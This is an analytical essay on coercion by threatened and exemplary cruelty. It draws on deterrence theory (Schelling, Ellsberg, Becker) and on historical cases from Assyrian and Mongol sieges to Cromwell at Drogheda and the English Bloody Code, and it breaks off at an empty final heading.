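# Exemplary cruelty and threatened suffering as a coercive strategy

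## What makes a threat of suffering work

Coercion means getting someone to choose what you want by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. Rulers, armies, pirates and slave owners have coerced people with threats of death, mutilation and enslavement, and governments now do it with bombs and missiles. Often they have hurt some people mainly to warn others, a practice called exemplary punishment. A theory of such threats took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, as American strategists tried to work out what nuclear weapons were good for. Its main ideas also apply to the much older case of an army outside a walled town.

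A besieging commander may offer to spare the townspeople if they open the gate. If they refuse, his soldiers will kill or enslave them once the wall is down. The economist Thomas Schelling quotes one such offer from Herodotus in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Persian envoys were to promise certain Ionian cities that, if they deserted their allies, the Persians would not burn their houses or temples or treat them more harshly than before. If the cities insisted on fighting, the envoys were to threaten that the Persians would sell the people as slaves, castrate the boys, carry the girls off to Bactria and confiscate the land.

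The commander could also break the wall and take the town without sending a herald, and then the townspeople's wishes would hardly matter. This is brute force, which means taking or holding something without needing the other side's compliance. *Coercion Theory* (2020), Biddle's introduction for military officers, explains that coercion is difficult even for the strong because the people threatened make the decision. Coercion is still attractive because brute force can win only what requires no cooperation. It can take a wall or a field, but somebody has to choose to plough the field and pay the tax. The two can look the same from the ground and differ only in purpose. An army may burn a village to clear the land or to make the next village submit.

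The herald's threat is compellence because it is meant to make the town do something. If the commander had warned the town a year earlier not to shelter his enemies, that would have been deterrence, a threat meant to prevent an action.

Cruelty also differs by purpose. It is instrumental when the suffering is a means to something else, as when a commander tortures prisoners in sight of a town's wall to get the gate opened. He would stop if a bribe worked as well and cost less. If he values the suffering for itself, his cruelty is intrinsic, and a bribe would not replace it. Real motives mix, but the difference matters for bargaining because a man who most wants to see the town suffer has little reason to offer it a way out.

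### The condition for yielding

The townspeople have to compare two bad prospects. Call the threatened harm H. Call the cost of complying C: the tribute, the garrison, the lost independence, counting only what they would lose by submitting and would not lose by refusing. Let p be the chance that they suffer H after resisting. It is below one because relief may arrive, the wall may hold, or the commander may be bluffing. Let q be the chance that they suffer H after complying, because the commander lied or his soldiers did not obey him. Both chances are the town's own estimates. Resistance then costs pH on average, and compliance costs C + qH. The town does better to yield when C + qH is less than pH, or, rearranged, when

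C < (p − q)H.

Set H at 100 and C at 30, and vary the two chances.

| p | q | Cost of resisting | Cost of complying | (p − q)H | The town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | yields |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 70 | 20 | resists |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 90 | 100 | 20 | resists |

In the first row, the town avoids 50 units of expected harm by giving up 30, so it opens the gate. In the second, it would avoid only 20, so it keeps the gate shut, even though the army is just as dangerous to resist. The third row describes a much crueler army, which nearly always sacks towns that fight and usually sacks towns that surrender, yet it gets less than the first army. Cruelty to those who comply undermines the threat, and once p and q are equal, increasing H cannot restore it because the right-hand side remains zero.

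The threat can still work if promises are occasionally broken. With p at 0.6, the town yields for any q below 0.3. If q stayed at 0.4, the commander could in principle still make the town yield by threatening something worse than 150. The arithmetic treats a 60 per cent chance of ruin as 60 per cent as bad as certain ruin, which frightened people may well not do. It shows whether raising each quantity makes the town more or less likely to yield, but it is a poor guide to what a particular town council will decide.

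Credibility is how strongly a target believes that a threat or promise will be kept, so a credible threat means a high p. Assurance is the target's reason to believe that complying will spare it the harm, so good assurance means a low q.

In 427 BC, Sparta was besieging Plataea, a small city allied to Athens. According to Thucydides, the Spartan commander could have stormed it but had orders not to, because Sparta wanted to be able to claim at a later peace that Plataea had come over voluntarily. He offered to accept the city's surrender if the Plataeans took the Spartans as their judges, who would punish the guilty, but no one without legal process. The defenders had run out of food and surrendered. Five judges arrived from Sparta and asked each man whether he had done Sparta and its allies any service in the war. When a man answered that he had not, they had him killed. They killed at least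 two hundred Plataeans and twenty-five Athenians this way, and the Spartans enslaved the women. The episode doesn't test the condition, because starving people could hardly have refused the terms, but any town that still had food and heard the story had reason to raise its estimate of q.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) lists several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. One is that more than one enemy can hurt it, and a bargain with one may not bind the rest. The Plataeans suspected that Sparta was condemning them to please the Thebans, who hated them. In 1757 a British garrison of 2,300 surrendered Fort William Henry to the French on agreed terms. France's Native allies had come for plunder and felt cheated of it by those terms, so they attacked the retreating columns and caused dozens of casualties. The French general had lost control of his allies rather than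 planned a deception.

A threatener may also make several demands and attach the same punishment to all of them, so that giving way on one brings no relief. A concession may reveal so much about past misdeeds that it leads to a harsher demand. A threatener may also punish those who comply in order to warn others. Henry Kissinger pressed for air strikes on Cambodia in 1975 even after it had released the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez*, and by Pauly's account he was thinking of future hostage-takers. Such punishment may raise p in the eyes of onlookers, but it also raises q.

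Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the general difficulty that making a threat more believable tends to make the promise of mercy less believable. He offers it as an explanation for why strong states' threats fail so often, which would otherwise be odd. By different counts, threats by the United States have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, and stronger states in general have succeeded in only 36 per cent of attempts at compellence. Biddle cites a similar figure, about 35 per cent, from a review of five studies. These rates probably understate coercion's success a little, because they leave out cases where a weak neighbour gives way before anyone makes a threat. The rates alone also cannot show whether threats failed because q was too high, p too low or C too large.

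*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports an experiment that separated belief in a threat from belief in the assurance that accompanies it. It asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imagined crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Respondents read that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region and, separately, that China had either kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or made further demands. On five-point scales, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.18. The kept bargain raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

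Greater power still helped China on balance, because it raised p more than q. The respondents were also members of the public answering a questionnaire about distant islands, and they faced no military threat themselves. Even so, the results show that people weigh the two chances separately and that power raises both.

Stronger assurances are not always needed, though. In the model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, threats are useful across a wide range of disputes, but assurances are necessary only where war would otherwise result. This matches the first row of the table, where q is already so low that lowering it further changes nothing.

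### The threatener's problem after a refusal

If the town refuses, the commander can no longer get the quick surrender he wanted. Carrying out the threat will mean a loss, K, of soldiers' lives, weeks of the campaigning season, and houses and taxpayers he might have used. Even if he storms the wall, the massacre afterwards does not help him capture the town, so he gains nothing from that town in return for K.

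In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) described the problem as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. He observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out is usually irrational or harmful to the threatener. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* contrast threats with promises, since someone who makes a promise has to give something up when it succeeds, while someone who makes a threat has to do so when it fails. The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines a move as extortion only if the extorter would be worse off carrying out the threat than dropping it.

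Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own alone. In the simplest version, the commander never harms a town that complies, and there are two equilibria. In one, the commander plans to sack the town if it resists, and the town yields. The town would lose by switching to resistance, and the commander gains nothing by softening a plan he never has to use. In the other, the commander plans to do nothing, and the town resists. Coercion succeeds in the first equilibrium, but only because of a plan the commander would abandon if the town resisted, since sacking it would then leave him worse off by K. If each party must be willing to carry out its plan when the time comes, a requirement called subgame perfection, only the second equilibrium remains. The town anticipates this, sets p at zero, and resists.

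K affects mercy as well. If hurting people is costly and brings nothing, the commander has no reason to hurt those who surrender, and q falls to zero along with p. That is why theorists long took assurance for granted, as Pauly complains. If the commander instead enjoys massacre so much that K is negative, he will sack the town whether it resists or not. Both p and q then go to one, and the town again has no reason to yield. Successful coercion takes a commander who will carry out the costly threat if the town refuses and refrain if it surrenders, and the town has to believe both.

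So the threat needs some further reason to be believed. One is commitment, a step that makes a threat or promise difficult or damaging to abandon later. Ellsberg named four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit that one loses by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the old example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expected it to retreat now faces soldiers who can only fight. Schelling also concludes that it does not always help to be thought fully rational and in control of oneself. His example is the bomb-maker in Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, whom the police leave alone because they believe he would blow himself up with them.

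Shakespeare's Henry V uses this last method before Harfleur, in a speech that Schelling also quotes. The king warns the town to yield while his soldiers still obey him, because nobody will be able to restrain them once they are through the wall. The threat no longer depends on whether a massacre would be worthwhile for Henry, so the town can ignore K. But the warning raises p in a way that may lower q, because it gives the townspeople reason to doubt that the same soldiers would obey him if the gate opened peacefully.

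### Rationality without benevolence

Rationality here means only choosing effective ways to achieve given ends. A commander can be rational whether he wants tribute, revenge or a quiet province. Benevolence means caring whether other people suffer, and the Athenian debate over Mytilene in 427 BC shows how separate it can be from rationality.

Mytilene, an ally of Athens, had revolted and lost, and the Athenians voted to put its people to death. The next day they had second thoughts and debated the decision again. In Thucydides's version of the speeches, Cleon urged them to go ahead, to teach the other allies that the penalty for rebellion is death. Diodotus opposed him but did not plead for mercy. He said he would recommend killing or sparing the Mytileneans only if it served Athens, whatever they deserved.

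His main argument concerned q. As things stood, a rebel city that saw it could not win would come to terms while it could still repay the cost of the war and pay tribute afterwards. If surrender gained them nothing, rebel cities would prepare better and hold out to the last, and Athens would pay for a long siege only to capture a ruin that yielded no revenue. He also argued about p: people who revolt expect to win, so a harsher penalty they don't expect to face does little to deter them. Cleon had half conceded this when he complained that the fate of earlier rebels had taught Mytilene nothing, though he blamed Athens for having treated the city too well.

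Diodotus won by a narrow vote, and a second ship reached the island just in time to stop the massacre. The Athenians still executed more than a thousand men as ringleaders, on Cleon's motion, pulled down the walls and divided most of the island's land among Athenian shareholders. Thucydides's account doesn't settle which speaker was right about the other allies. Diodotus's argument saved most of the city on the grounds that dead people pay no tribute, and he said he would have advised the killing if it had benefited Athens.

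Better reasoning could change several parts of this structure at once. A town might judge p and q more accurately and call more bluffs. A commander might see that killing people who have surrendered makes his next offer less believable, but he might also see how much he could gain by making a threat impossible to withdraw. These changes don't all have the same effect, so whether more or fewer people suffer depends on which parts of the structure change when the parties reason better.

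## Massacre of cities that resisted, from Assyria to 1649

Diodotus wanted rebel cities to know that surrender would save them. Many conquerors combined that promise with the kind of threat Cleon preferred: they would spare a town that opened its gates but kill the men, or everyone, in one that resisted. A commander loses K by massacring a town, but if he has thirty more to take, he may recover that loss when others hear the news and surrender.

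Ashurnasirpal II, king of Assyria from 883 to 859 BC, boasted in his annals of leaving in power the rulers who brought him silver and cattle, and of punishing cities that resisted. At Tela, which fought, he cut off prisoners' hands, noses and ears, blinded many of them, and burned boys and girls. At Suru, where rebels had killed his governor, the nobles came out and begged for mercy, but he flayed the rebels among them and covered a pillar with their skins. His masons carved the annals in a temple, where few people could read them, so they are poor evidence of what other towns had heard. The Second Book of Kings gives a better picture of what Assyria offered cities that surrendered. In its account of 701 BC, an Assyrian officer stands below the wall of Jerusalem and calls out in Hebrew, so that ordinary people can understand. He says that if they come out, each will eat from his own vine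 until the king moves them to a land as good as their own.

Deuteronomy 20 states the bargain as law. An Israelite army must offer terms to a distant city before attacking. If the city opens its gates, its people become forced labourers. If it fights, the army kills every man and keeps the women, children and cattle. For cities in the land where the Israelites are to live, the law requires no offer, and the army must kill everyone so that nobody can teach the Israelites to worship other gods. This part of the law isn't coercion, because surrender can't save those cities. Most scholars date the book centuries after the wars it concerns, so it is better evidence that people knew the rule than that any army followed it.

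### The Mongols in Khwarazm, 1219 to 1221

In 1219 Genghis Khan invaded Khwarazm, an empire that covered much of Central Asia and Iran. *The History of the World-Conqueror*, by the Persian official Juvaini, gives the fullest account of what Genghis demanded of its towns and how they answered.

The people of Zarnuq, on the road to Bukhara, shut themselves in their citadel when the Mongol army appeared. Genghis Khan sent a Muslim envoy, Danishmand Hajib, who warned them that the citadel would be level ground within an hour if they fought, and promised that their lives and property would be safe if they submitted. They surrendered after making him agree to answer personally for any harm the Mongols did to those who came out. The Mongols spared them, flattened the citadel and took the young men to use in the attack on Bukhara. They also kept their agreement with the people of Nur, the next town,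 who left their houses for the army to loot and kept their animals and whatever they needed to live. Genghis Khan asked Nur for 1,500 dinars as well, the amount of the sultan's fixed taxes there, and the women's earrings covered half of it.

The Mongols demanded that Tirmiz, a fortress town on the river Oxus, surrender and pull down its walls. The townspeople refused, trusting the walls, half of which stood in the river. The Mongols stormed the town on the eleventh day, drove everyone out onto the plain, divided them among the soldiers and killed them.

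Herat surrendered in 1221 to Genghis Khan's son Tolui, who killed the sultan's soldiers and spared the townspeople. Later that year the sultan's heir, Jalal al-Din, beat a Mongol army. His victory encouraged the people of Herat, who now had reason to think the Mongols were less likely to return and punish them, and they killed the governors the Mongols had left. A second Mongol army took the city in 1222 after about six months and massacred the population.

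The bargain did not cover the sultan's professional soldiers. At Fanakat the garrison fought for three days and asked for quarter on the fourth, and the Mongols killed every soldier but spared the townspeople. At Samarkand they shaved the fronts of the captured Turkish soldiers' heads in the Mongol fashion to calm them, then killed more than thirty thousand of them that night. For these soldiers, q was close to one, and they behaved as the condition for yielding predicts. In Bukhara the townspeople opened the gates, but the sultan's troops, Juvaini writes, feared for their lives and kept up night attacks until the Mongols burned most of the city to reach them.

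The massacre at Balkh is harder to explain, because the city's leading men had come out with presents and submitted. Genghis Khan had the people brought onto the plain as if for a census and then had them all killed, because Jalal al-Din was still at large and the Mongols did not trust promises made by the region's people.

### How far to trust the chroniclers

Juvaini reports that after the fall of Urgench, the capital of Khwarazm, each Mongol soldier had twenty-four people to execute. An army of 50,000 would then have killed 1.2 million. He says he heard a total so large that he did not believe it and left it out. Other Persian chroniclers were less careful and gave more than a million dead for each of several cities. Most historians think the cities were too small for such figures and read them as a measure of shock, but they do not doubt that the Mongols carried out huge massacres.

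They have also questioned particular stories. The Russian historian Barthold doubted that Genghis Khan made prisoners clean rice for his army and then killed them all. A chronicler who never hid Mongol cruelty does not mention it, and later writers told the same story about Timur. What happened at Balkh is also disputed. Ibn al-Athir, an Arab historian who died in 1233, wrote that the Mongols spared the city after it surrendered, and a Chinese monk who passed it in 1222 heard that its people had recently rebelled. If he heard correctly, Balkh, like Herat, rebelled after surrendering.

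Juvaini, who governed Baghdad for the Mongols, began the book (*Ta'rikh-i Jahan-Gusha* in Persian) some thirty years after the invasion. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, he complained of having only a few hours at night to write, and he seems never to have revised it. As a Mongol official, he had reason to present massacres as responses to resistance, but he also reports that the Mongols killed people at Balkh and Ghazna who had submitted. His account of who died and who lived is therefore more useful than his totals, and *Mongol Genocides of the Thirteenth Century* (2023) similarly judges that the Mongols massacred widely but more judiciously than one might expect.

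Timur, who built an empire across Iran and Central Asia in the late fourteenth century, accepted the surrender of Isfahan in 1387. The townspeople then rose at night and killed the soldiers and tax collectors he had sent in. He ordered each unit of his army to deliver a fixed number of heads. He evidently had to push his men into the massacre, since some did not want to kill fellow Muslims and bought heads to fill their quota. He had the heads stacked in towers where travellers would see them. The historian Hafiz-i Abru went round half the city and counted 28 towers of about 1,500 heads each, or about 42,000 heads. Another court historian gives 70,000 for the whole city, which is in the same range.

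### Siege customs in Europe and Drogheda

European armies had their own version of the rule. A garrison that yielded when summoned could usually expect terms. If it refused and the attackers stormed the town, they could by custom kill the garrison and sack the town. Captains often agreed to surrender on a fixed date unless a relieving army came first, which let them give up without disgrace. Harfleur made such an agreement with Henry V in 1415. A chaplain in his army wrote that the king had offered the town peace according to Deuteronomy 20.

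Storming a breach was about the most dangerous thing a soldier could do, and armies paid badly and late, so the chance to sack the city was part of his pay. That made a warning like the one Shakespeare gives Henry easy to believe.

In 1649 Oliver Cromwell brought the English Parliament's army to Ireland to defeat an alliance of royalists and Irish Catholics. On 10 September he called on Drogheda to surrender. In the copy of his summons in the Archives Hub's *Viceroys and Chief Secretaries*, he warns the governor, Arthur Aston, that if Aston refuses he will have no cause to blame Cromwell. Aston refused. The army stormed the town the next day and killed about 3,000 people, most of them soldiers. Historians still argue about how many were civilians.

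Cromwell immediately used the news to threaten Dundalk. On 12 September he wrote to its commander that he had offered Drogheda mercy, that the town had brought the evil on itself by refusing, and that Dundalk could now prevent bloodshed by surrendering. He told William Lenthall, the Speaker of the House of Commons, that the killing was God's judgement on men who had shed innocent blood, by which he meant the killing of Protestants in the Irish rising of 1641, and that it would tend to prevent bloodshed in future. Without such grounds, he wrote, these actions could only cause remorse and regret.

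The first ground would justify the massacre even if no other town heard of it, but it fits Drogheda badly, since many of the dead were English royalists. The second depends entirely on what other garrisons did next. Cromwell repeated the second ground in another letter, *Letter 105* in his collected correspondence, where he reports the enemy's terror and predicts that "this bitterness will save much effusion of blood".

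Even within Drogheda, Cromwell varied the punishment. Soldiers in one tower went on shooting after their position was hopeless. When they surrendered, his men killed the officers and every tenth soldier and shipped the rest to Barbados. He spared all the soldiers in another tower but sent them to Barbados too.

The first results seemed to prove him right. The garrisons of Trim and Dundalk fled. On 27 September he reported in *Letter 107* that the three castles and the harbour fort at Carlingford had surrendered when summoned. The title of *Letters from Ireland*, which Parliament published in October, also listed Newry among his successes. But in October Wexford tried to bargain, and his troops broke in during the talks and killed perhaps 2,000 people. Waterford then held out against him. Clonmel's defenders killed well over a thousand of his soldiers in May 1650, yet he still gave the townspeople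 terms after the garrison slipped away. *A letter from the Right Honorable, the Lord Lieutenant of Ireland*, printed in December 1649, lists Bandon and Kinsale among his gains, but fear was hardly the only reason he gained them, because many of the English Protestants there already preferred Parliament's side.

### Other reasons for a massacre

The simplest alternative to the strategic explanation is that the soldiers wanted loot. Tughril, who founded the Seljuk empire in the eleventh century, hoped to tax the cities he took, while his followers claimed a right to plunder them. *Barbarians Through the Gate* (Smith and Gray, 2024) uses his case to argue that whether a city was plundered or taxed depended on how easily the followers could leave. Cavalry could ride off to raid for themselves or join a more generous lord, so their ruler had to let them plunder. Foot soldiers could not leave as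 easily. If this is right, the Visigoths, who migrated as a whole people but fought largely on foot, should have destroyed less than steppe armies did.

To test this, they collected 820 successful captures of cities in Europe and Asia between AD 1 and 1500, about 46 per cent of them in Europe. They used only 392 of these in their regressions, or 357 with geographical controls, and don't explain the drop in the draft. After controlling for region and century, they found that armies that relied on mobile troops were about 27 percentage points more likely to destroy a captured city. Once they controlled for an army's reliance on mobile troops, the mobility of the whole group added about 4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

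The published article (Smith and Gray 2025, *Enemy Through the Gates*) covers the period up to 1799 and reports the same contrast between troops and group. The 27-point figure comes from the draft, which covered fewer centuries, so it may differ in the article. The article also links mobile troops to plunder in general. In the draft, that link was clear only when the coding included cases where the sources merely implied plunder.

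"Destruction" here means damage to buildings, not killing. At Zarnuq, for example, the Mongols flattened the citadel but spared the people. The result shows that a city's fate depended partly on who took it, which is hard to explain if every conqueror was simply making an example. Strategy may still have played a part, since steppe armies may have needed terror more because sieges took them a lot of time and resources.

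A revolt in Bukhara closely fits the argument about leaders and followers. In 1238 or 1239, almost twenty years after the city submitted, a sieve-maker who claimed magical powers led an uprising and drove out the Mongols. Their army came back, killed about twenty thousand of his followers and had the whole population led outside. In Juvaini's telling, the soldiers were eager to kill the people and carry off their property and children, but Mahmud Yalavach, the minister in charge of the region, stopped them. He asked how they could kill thousands for the wickedness of a few, and destroy a city that he and they had worked so long to restore. He got them to refer the matter to the Great Khan, Ögedei, who spared the city. Yalavach's point about the work of restoring the city is close to Diodotus's argument about tribute.

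Loot explains other massacres less well. The Mongols got Nur's goods without killing anyone, and an army that kills a population loses people it could sell. Thomas of Spalato, a Dalmatian churchman who collected refugees' reports of the Mongol invasion of Hungary in 1241 and 1242, described soldiers beheading a crowd of captives and leaving their clothes on them. He thought the soldiers wanted to show that they had not killed for plunder. Gießauf, in *A Programme of Terror and Cruelty*, takes this as evidence of deliberate intimidation, but Thomas was a hostile writer guessing at a motive. At Tirmiz, however, the Mongols cut open the dead to look for pearls after a woman told them she had swallowed hers.

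If revenge drove a massacre, its severity would depend on the attackers' own losses. The clearest case is Bamiyan, where a bolt from the walls killed Genghis Khan's favourite grandson. Genghis ordered his men to kill every person and animal and take no prisoners. Elsewhere he usually kept craftsmen and young men, so here he gave up people he could have used. Yet he also made an example of the place by naming it "Bad Town", whereas he had named Zarnuq "Fortunate Town".

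An army may also kill people so that they can't revolt behind it after it moves on. Juvaini gives this reason for the killings at Balkh. It also explains the killing of captured garrisons better than deterrence does, since a commander who wanted garrisons to surrender would not kill the ones that did. Gießauf counts killing enemy rulers and nobles among the main aims of Mongol strategy, because they could organise resistance. Such killing is brute force, and it can undermine coercion by raising q.

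The Mongols also had a doctrine that the whole world was theirs by right, so a town could only submit or rebel, as Samuel White explains in an essay on their laws of war for the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*. Only fragments of the law survive. One rule forbids peace with anyone who has not submitted, and another forbids plunder before the general gives permission. In 1251 the Great Khan Möngke told his brother Hülegü to treat kindly everyone who obeyed and to humiliate whoever resisted. In most towns the Mongols would have acted much the same whether they were following doctrine or strategy, so the two motives can be distinguished only where following the doctrine went against Mongol interests. Bukhara in 1239 was one such case, and Ögedei spared the city.

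### Whether massacre brought later surrenders

We can't tell from any of these motives whether terror worked. A massacre committed for revenge might still frighten the next town into opening its gates, and one meant as a warning might fail to frighten anyone. We can't tell from Smith and Gray's sample either. It reasonably leaves out failed sieges, because they study what victors did with captured cities. It also probably includes few towns that surrendered at the first summons, since such towns would seldom appear in the compendiums of battles they drew their list from.

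An invented example shows how much this hides. Suppose two armies each summon 100 towns to surrender. The first massacres every town it has to storm. Seventy towns surrender and 30 fight, of which 20 fall. The second army spares everyone. Forty towns surrender and 60 fight, of which 40 fall. A list of cities taken by storm would contain 20 massacres and 40 acts of mercy, and each army would have taken two thirds of the towns that fought it. The list would not show that the first army won 30 more surrenders. If massacre had instead made towns fight harder, as Diodotus expected, the list might not show that either.

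To find out whether massacres led other towns to surrender, a historian would need records of every town an army summoned to surrender or passed by, including those that held out. The records should give the date of each summons, the terms, the town's answer, the state of its walls and its hope of relief. They should also show whether the town had heard of an earlier massacre, and whether the commander had kept his word to towns that surrendered. The best comparison would be between similar towns facing the same army, where some had heard the news and others had not because a messenger was late.

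Even then, news of a massacre usually travels with news of a victory. Carlingford's defenders may have feared Cromwell's revenge, or they may have noticed that his guns had opened Drogheda's walls in two days. Separating these explanations would require comparing the effect of a storm followed by massacre with that of an equally quick storm followed by mercy. Cromwell's claim that killing the garrison would save lives overall needs still more evidence. To test it, one would add the deaths at Drogheda to any at Wexford or Clonmel that happened because people no longer trusted his terms, then compare the total with the deaths avoided in sieges that never took place. Many of his summonses and the governors' replies survive, so Ireland in 1649 and 1650 would be a reasonable place to start.

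## Public execution as deterrence, 1500 to 1868

Unlike Cromwell, who could move on to the next garrison after Drogheda, a ruler who punishes his own subjects has to go on living among them. The Florentine diplomat Niccolò Machiavelli considered how such a ruler could frighten people without making them desperate.

Machiavelli's main example in *The Prince*, written in 1513, is Cesare Borgia, a pope's son who had conquered the Romagna, a lawless region of Italy. Borgia gave full powers there to a harsh governor, Remirro de Orco, who quickly restored order and made himself hated. One morning in December 1502 the people of Cesena found Remirro's body in the square, next to a block and a bloody knife. Machiavelli, who was with Borgia as an envoy, wrote that the sight left them "satisfied and dismayed". They were satisfied because Borgia seemed to be blaming the cruelty on Remirro, and perhaps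 because they wanted revenge. They had reason to be dismayed because Borgia could do the same to anyone if he did it to his own governor.

Machiavelli called cruelty "well used" when a ruler inflicts it all at once, because his safety requires it, and then stops. He called it badly used when it starts small and grows. He reasoned that subjects can't trust a ruler when they think q, the chance of suffering harm after complying, is high, so the ruler must always be ready to use force. Agathocles of Syracuse had the senators and the richest citizens killed in one morning, and by Machiavelli's account his own people never conspired against him afterwards. But Oliverotto da Fermo seized his town in much the same way, and a year later Borgia had him strangled. Borgia lost almost everything soon after his father died in 1503, though Machiavelli pointed out that the people of the Romagna waited for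 him for more than a month.

### Damiens and the Bloody Code

In January 1757 Robert-François Damiens, a servant, stabbed Louis XV of France with a penknife and wounded him slightly. The judges of the Parlement of Paris had him tortured and then pulled apart by horses before a large crowd. They copied the sentence given to François Ravaillac, who had killed Henri IV in 1610. Ravaillac's execution was famous, but it hadn't deterred Damiens. This one failure doesn't prove that the penalty was useless, because we don't know how many others it deterred.

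English courts hanged people for much smaller offences. About 50 offences carried the death penalty in 1688 and more than 200 did by 1820, under what historians call the Bloody Code. King (2012), in *Why was London the 'state slaughterhouse' of eighteenth-century England?*, mentions stealing a sheep, picking a pocket and giving food to a gypsy among them. The total exaggerates how much the law had grown, since some statutes were very narrow, such as one against stealing stone from a particular bridge.

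Most people condemned to death were not hanged. The historian Vic Gatrell estimated that courts in England and Wales sentenced about 35,000 people to death between 1770 and 1830, and that about 7,000 of them were hanged. The Crown spared most of the others, often on condition that they went to a penal colony. A lower rate of execution did not always mean fewer hangings. At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, 67 per cent of those convicted of capital crimes other than murder were hanged in 1760 and 36 per cent in 1784, but the number hanged rose from 6 to 60.

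### What the spectacle was for

The usual justification for public execution was that it frightened other people out of committing crimes. Flogging a labourer may make him work harder afterwards, but hanging a thief can deter only other people. Officials hung some murderers' bodies in chains beside main roads so that travellers would see them. Judges also hanged more people when crime seemed to be rising, which makes sense if they meant to frighten others.

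Officials believed that public executions deterred crime through fear, but the crowds often seemed unafraid. Spectators drank and cheered, and thieves picked their pockets, although picking pockets was a capital crime until 1808. In 1846 Charles Dickens cited a clergyman who had questioned 167 people under sentence of death and found only three who had never watched an execution. This figure means little unless we know how many of their law-abiding neighbours had also watched one, because hangings were free to attend and took place in London as often as ten times a year.

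The French philosopher Michel Foucault opened *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with the death of Damiens and explained it differently. He argued that a crime was an attack on the king, whose will was the law, and that the execution was extreme in order to show that no subject could match the king's power. That explains why judges punished a slight wound so severely, whether or not the punishment frightened future assassins. The display needed a crowd to witness it, but the crowd could side with the condemned. At Versailles in 1788 people stormed the scaffold, freed a young man convicted of killing his father, and burned the wheel on which he was to die. Foucault thought such revolts were one reason why rulers gave up these displays. His account fits England less well because, as the historian Thomas Laqueur pointed out, English officials took little trouble over the staging, and London hangings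 looked more like a rough holiday than a royal ceremony.

In *Property, Authority and the Criminal Law* (1975), Douglas Hay asked why England's rulers kept adding capital offences but spared most of the people convicted of them, which was odd if they wanted only to frighten thieves. He argued that they valued the power to choose whom to spare. A condemned man's best hope was often a letter from a landowner or an employer, so the poor had reason to stay on good terms with such people and to be grateful when they helped. The threat therefore rewarded deference as well as discouraging theft, since p, the chance of suffering the penalty, was lower for a man with a patron.

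Historians disagree about how much patrons mattered. Some argue that judges looked mainly at the prisoner's age and character and the seriousness of the crime, and that many people who prosecuted thieves were of modest means. *New directions in the historiography of the administration the Bloody Code* reports a counter-argument that King's own evidence on petitions shows that support from higher social classes was crucial.

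Regional differences in hanging are hard to reconcile with Hay's account and with the argument from fear. *Rethinking the Bloody Code in Eighteenth-Century Britain* (King and Ward 2014) reports that in the third quarter of the eighteenth century executions were most common in London and became rarer with distance from it. Some Welsh and Scottish counties went decades without one. Landowners there evidently kept their authority, and owners kept most of their property, with very little hanging. But those counties may have had less theft to begin with, and everyone still knew that a judge could hang a thief.

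### Beccaria on certainty and speed

In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese nobleman Cesare Beccaria argued that a punishment needs to outweigh only what the criminal gains from the crime, and that any further suffering is useless. He thought a mild but certain penalty makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that people hope to escape. He also argued that punishment should come quickly, so that people connect it with the crime instead of seeing only a spectacle.

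Beccaria also thought that people get used to harsher punishments, so that after a century of use, the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did. He argued that extreme penalties make criminals bolder too, because someone who already faces the worst may commit further crimes to avoid being caught. Frequent pardons encourage people to hope for one, so he wanted laws mild enough to enforce without them. *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments* (Harcourt, 2013) quotes the closing rule of his book, that a punishment must be "public, speedy, necessary, the minimum possible in the given circumstances", proportionate and fixed by law.

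Beccaria opposed the death penalty partly because he thought it was a poor way to frighten people. He preferred lifelong forced labour, which spectators would see for years. He accepted that its pains might add up to more than those of death, but he thought that, because they were spread over a lifetime, they would frighten the onlooker more than they hurt the prisoner.

### Why rare and savage punishment looks cheap

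Following Beccaria's advice costs money because someone has to catch the criminals. The economist Gary Becker included that cost in a model in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). He assumed that people commit a crime when they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time.

The condition from the siege applies here too. C is now what a would-be thief gives up by staying honest, p is the chance that a court punishes him if he steals, and q is the chance that it punishes him even if he doesn't. He stays honest when C is less than (p − q)H. If courts never convict the innocent, q is zero and he stays honest when C is less than pH. A 50 per cent chance of a penalty (H) of 10 then deters as well as a 1 per cent chance of a penalty of 500. Suppose that 1,000 people offend under each of these policies.

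| Policy | p | H | pH | People punished | Total penalty inflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Rare and savage | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 10 | 5,000 |

Both policies produce the same number of crimes and the same total penalty, but the second state has to catch and convict only ten people. Becker wanted to minimise the sum of the damage from crime and the costs of catching, convicting and punishing offenders. If offenders respond only to pH, the state can always reduce that sum by lowering p and raising H to match, so the cheapest policy is to punish almost nobody and make the few punishments enormous.

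Becker counted the offender's suffering as a loss to society, so this result doesn't depend on the state enjoying cruelty or ignoring pain. He also noted that torture costs other people little, whereas prisons require spending on guards and buildings. He suggested that governments in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and similar countries punished severely because it saved on policemen, judges and juries. London had no large professional police force until 1829, and Parliament abolished most capital offences in the following decade. This timing fits his explanation but can't prove it.

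### Where the arithmetic breaks down

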